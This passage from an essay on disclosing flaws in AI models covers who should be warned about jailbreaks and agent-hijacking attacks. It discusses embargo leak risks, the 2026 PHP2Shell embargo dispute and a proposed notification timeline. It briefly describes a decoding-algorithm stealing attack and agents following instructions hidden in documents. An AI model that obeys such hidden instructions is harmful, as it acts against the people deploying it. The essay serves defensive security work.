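A finder usually knows who made a model, but not who has built something on it. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, which describes an attack on companies that build writing tools and similar products on models such as GPT-3. These companies choose a decoding algorithm, the rule for picking each next token from the model's probabilities, and may pay people to compare the results of different settings. In one of the paper's examples, that testing would cost $63,000. The attack recovered the settings with $0.80 to $40 of queries, depending on the version of GPT-3.

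The team tested the attack only on its own systems. It wrote that there were too many third parties to contact and that the paper would serve as disclosure. Nobody could have emailed them all individually, but OpenAI had an account for every API customer and could have messaged them all at once. The paper's ethics section doesn't mention asking OpenAI to do this. The omission mattered little here because a company stood to lose only some settings. Learning of a flaw from a conference paper would be much worse if the flaw let strangers take over a company's AI agent.

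| Deployer | Who can reach it | What it can do before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reseller | The developer, and often the finder | Filter requests for all its customers |
| App maker | The developer or reseller that bills it | Switch models, add a filter, limit what the model can do |
| Company that has fine-tuned a hosted model (trained it further on its own data) | The developer | The same, then retest its version after the fix |
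| Anyone running downloaded weights | Nobody reliably | The same, once it sees a public warning |

Limiting an agent's tools is often the best precaution, because it works even if nobody knows how to stop the attack. A company whose agent reads incoming email can block the agent from sending money or deleting files. Switching models is less reliable because a jailbreak or hijacking attack may also work on the replacement. The warning should therefore list any other models on which the finder has confirmed the attack.

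Most deployers can respond without knowing how the attack works. They only need a warning such as "Agents built on this model may follow instructions hidden in documents; require approval for payments until further notice." The few companies that write their own filters need more detail.

The developer is the obvious one to warn its customers, but it is reluctant to tell them that a product they pay for has a flaw. OpenAI's customers found out about its 2024 API change when their software stopped working. The finder can't force a developer to warn anyone, but it can ask for the date of the warning and say in its own report whether the developer sent one.

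### How quickly a secret spreads

Project Zero by default refuses to share reports with third parties, even ones that the flaw affects. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, with no consistent rule for who gets included. The arithmetic supports the worry about leaks. If each of 50 recipients keeps a secret with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one of them lets it out is

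1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

With five recipients, the chance of a leak would be about 5%. The 0.99 is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the companies leak independently.

Whether a 39% risk is too high depends on how likely outsiders are to find the flaw on their own. If they have less than a 1% chance of finding it during a 30-day embargo, nearly all the danger comes from the recipients, and the finder should tell very few people. If outsiders have a 50% chance, telling 50 deployers raises the total risk to about 70%, but the deployers can use the warning to protect themselves from attackers who would have found the flaw anyway.

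The finder can also reduce the risk of a leak by telling other companies closer to publication. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking over a month, spread evenly, then giving 50 companies the details three days before publication carries a risk of about 5%. The real risk is probably higher, since leaks tend to happen just before a release, when the most people are preparing for it.

Strict confidentiality also has drawbacks. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing originally asked for it, but it limited what they could tell security teams elsewhere. Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens* reported that in May 2026 Anthropic began letting the partners, by then about 50, share their findings more widely.

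### The PHP leak of October 2026

A recent embargo with many people waiting for the fix involved PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI's and Google's models had found two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that news of critical vulnerabilities in PHP got out a day before the planned release of the patch. According to *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026), the foundation accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploitation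 had justified shipping the fixes early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up and that Lorenc made the wrong call.

Chainguard was in a similar position to a cloud company that resells a rival's model. It could protect its own customers only by shipping something that attackers might study. Its early fix presumably helped those customers but put everyone still waiting at greater risk. The PHP Foundation and its partners might have avoided the argument by agreeing beforehand what evidence of an attack would end the embargo and who would decide.

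But secrecy had already partly failed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded one. A leak on the eve of release can't explain attempts that early, so someone had either found a flaw independently or heard about it through an earlier leak. One of the two flaws was certainly a rediscovery. The PHP Foundation had found it in 2024 and then stalled for months, according to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*.

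The damage seems to have been limited. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October the known successful attacks had only hit a researcher's decoy servers. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. They could do this without knowing exactly how the attack worked.

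InfoQ reported that many others spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix. Businesses that buy software with a model inside it may be worse off, since they often don't know which model it is, and an early warning helps only companies that can tell whether it applies to them.

### Announcing a flaw without the method

A lab can warn deployers without trusting 50 of them with a secret by announcing publicly that it has reported a flaw and withholding the details. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explains that the notice gives the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but leaves out technical details. It is meant for companies that build on the vendor's product and would otherwise hear nothing until a fix arrived.

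A public notice that a flaw has been reported would suit AI models quite well. Attackers already assume that a leading model has jailbreaks, so they learn little from hearing that a lab has reported one. For a hijacking flaw, the notice would also need to include the type of problem, or deployers wouldn't know which tools to limit.

Rivalry makes it harder to publish early notices. A lab that posted a weekly list of flaws it had reported in competitors' models would seem to be advertising, and the competitors couldn't respond without revealing the details. Willis conceded that early notices bring unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream, and the developer of a chatbot that no other company serves is in nearly that position. After the shutdown of Fable 5, labs also have reason to fear how a government might react to news of a "jailbreak" without the details. A coordinator would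 be a better publisher for such notices, particularly if it listed every lab's reports in one place.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both said they would move to those standards by the middle of 2027.

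The case for withholding the method is strong here. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so C_pub would stay high long after any ordinary deadline. Organisations can also start moving to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid, so the public didn't have to rely on the companies' word.

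The statement also shows that vagueness can do harm, because people who don't know what is affected have to guess. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times said the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. If two labs reached similar results separately, a third may not be far behind, so secrecy has probably gained months or a few years at most.

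### An order of notice

For a jailbreak or hijacking attack on a hosted model, with no sign that attackers are using it, these rules suggest the following order:

1. On the first day, the finder sends the affected developer the full evidence and a publication date 30 days away. Any other developer whose model has the same flaw gets the evidence for its own model. If nobody answers within a few days, the finder goes to a coordinator. Anthropic's 15 days would use up half the embargo.
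2. Within the first week, the developer or the finder gives the main cloud resellers enough detail to filter the attack.
3. By about the fourteenth day, the developer and resellers warn deployers which model is affected, what kind of flaw it has and what precautions to take. They leave out the method.
4. On the thirtieth day, the finder publishes a general description, the success rate before and after the fix, and the dates on which it told each company. Dangerous prompts stay private.

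If attackers are already using the flaw, the lab should take the first three steps on the same day and publish within a week. It should tell governments first only in the circumstances that would have justified Amazon's call about Fable 5. Models with open weights need the different waiting periods described for DeepSeek, because a fix won't reach every copy however long the lab waits.

The second step is to share an attack on one lab's model with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell other companies' models and also make their own. Sending it to their security teams under terms that forbid using it for anything but defense would make misuse less likely, but the affected developer may still object. If it does, it should have to show that it can protect the resellers' customers some other way.

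The third step is the weakest. It depends on a developer that would rather say nothing. A warning to thousands of customers will also reach the press within hours, so the finder should write it expecting everyone to read it. Some deployers will do nothing until they see a working attack, and the warning leaves out the prompts that might persuade them.

The 30-day period is also partly a guess, because nobody has measured how often attackers rediscover jailbreaks. Only the labs have enough reports to do so. Anthropic already publishes dated cryptographic commitments for software flaws that it has reported or plans to report. A coordinator could collect dated jailbreak reports from several labs and count how often two reports describe the same technique. *Policy Pulse* reported that around 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a shared response team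 called Akrites in June 2026. It serves critical open-source software projects, and its announced remit does not cover the members' own models.
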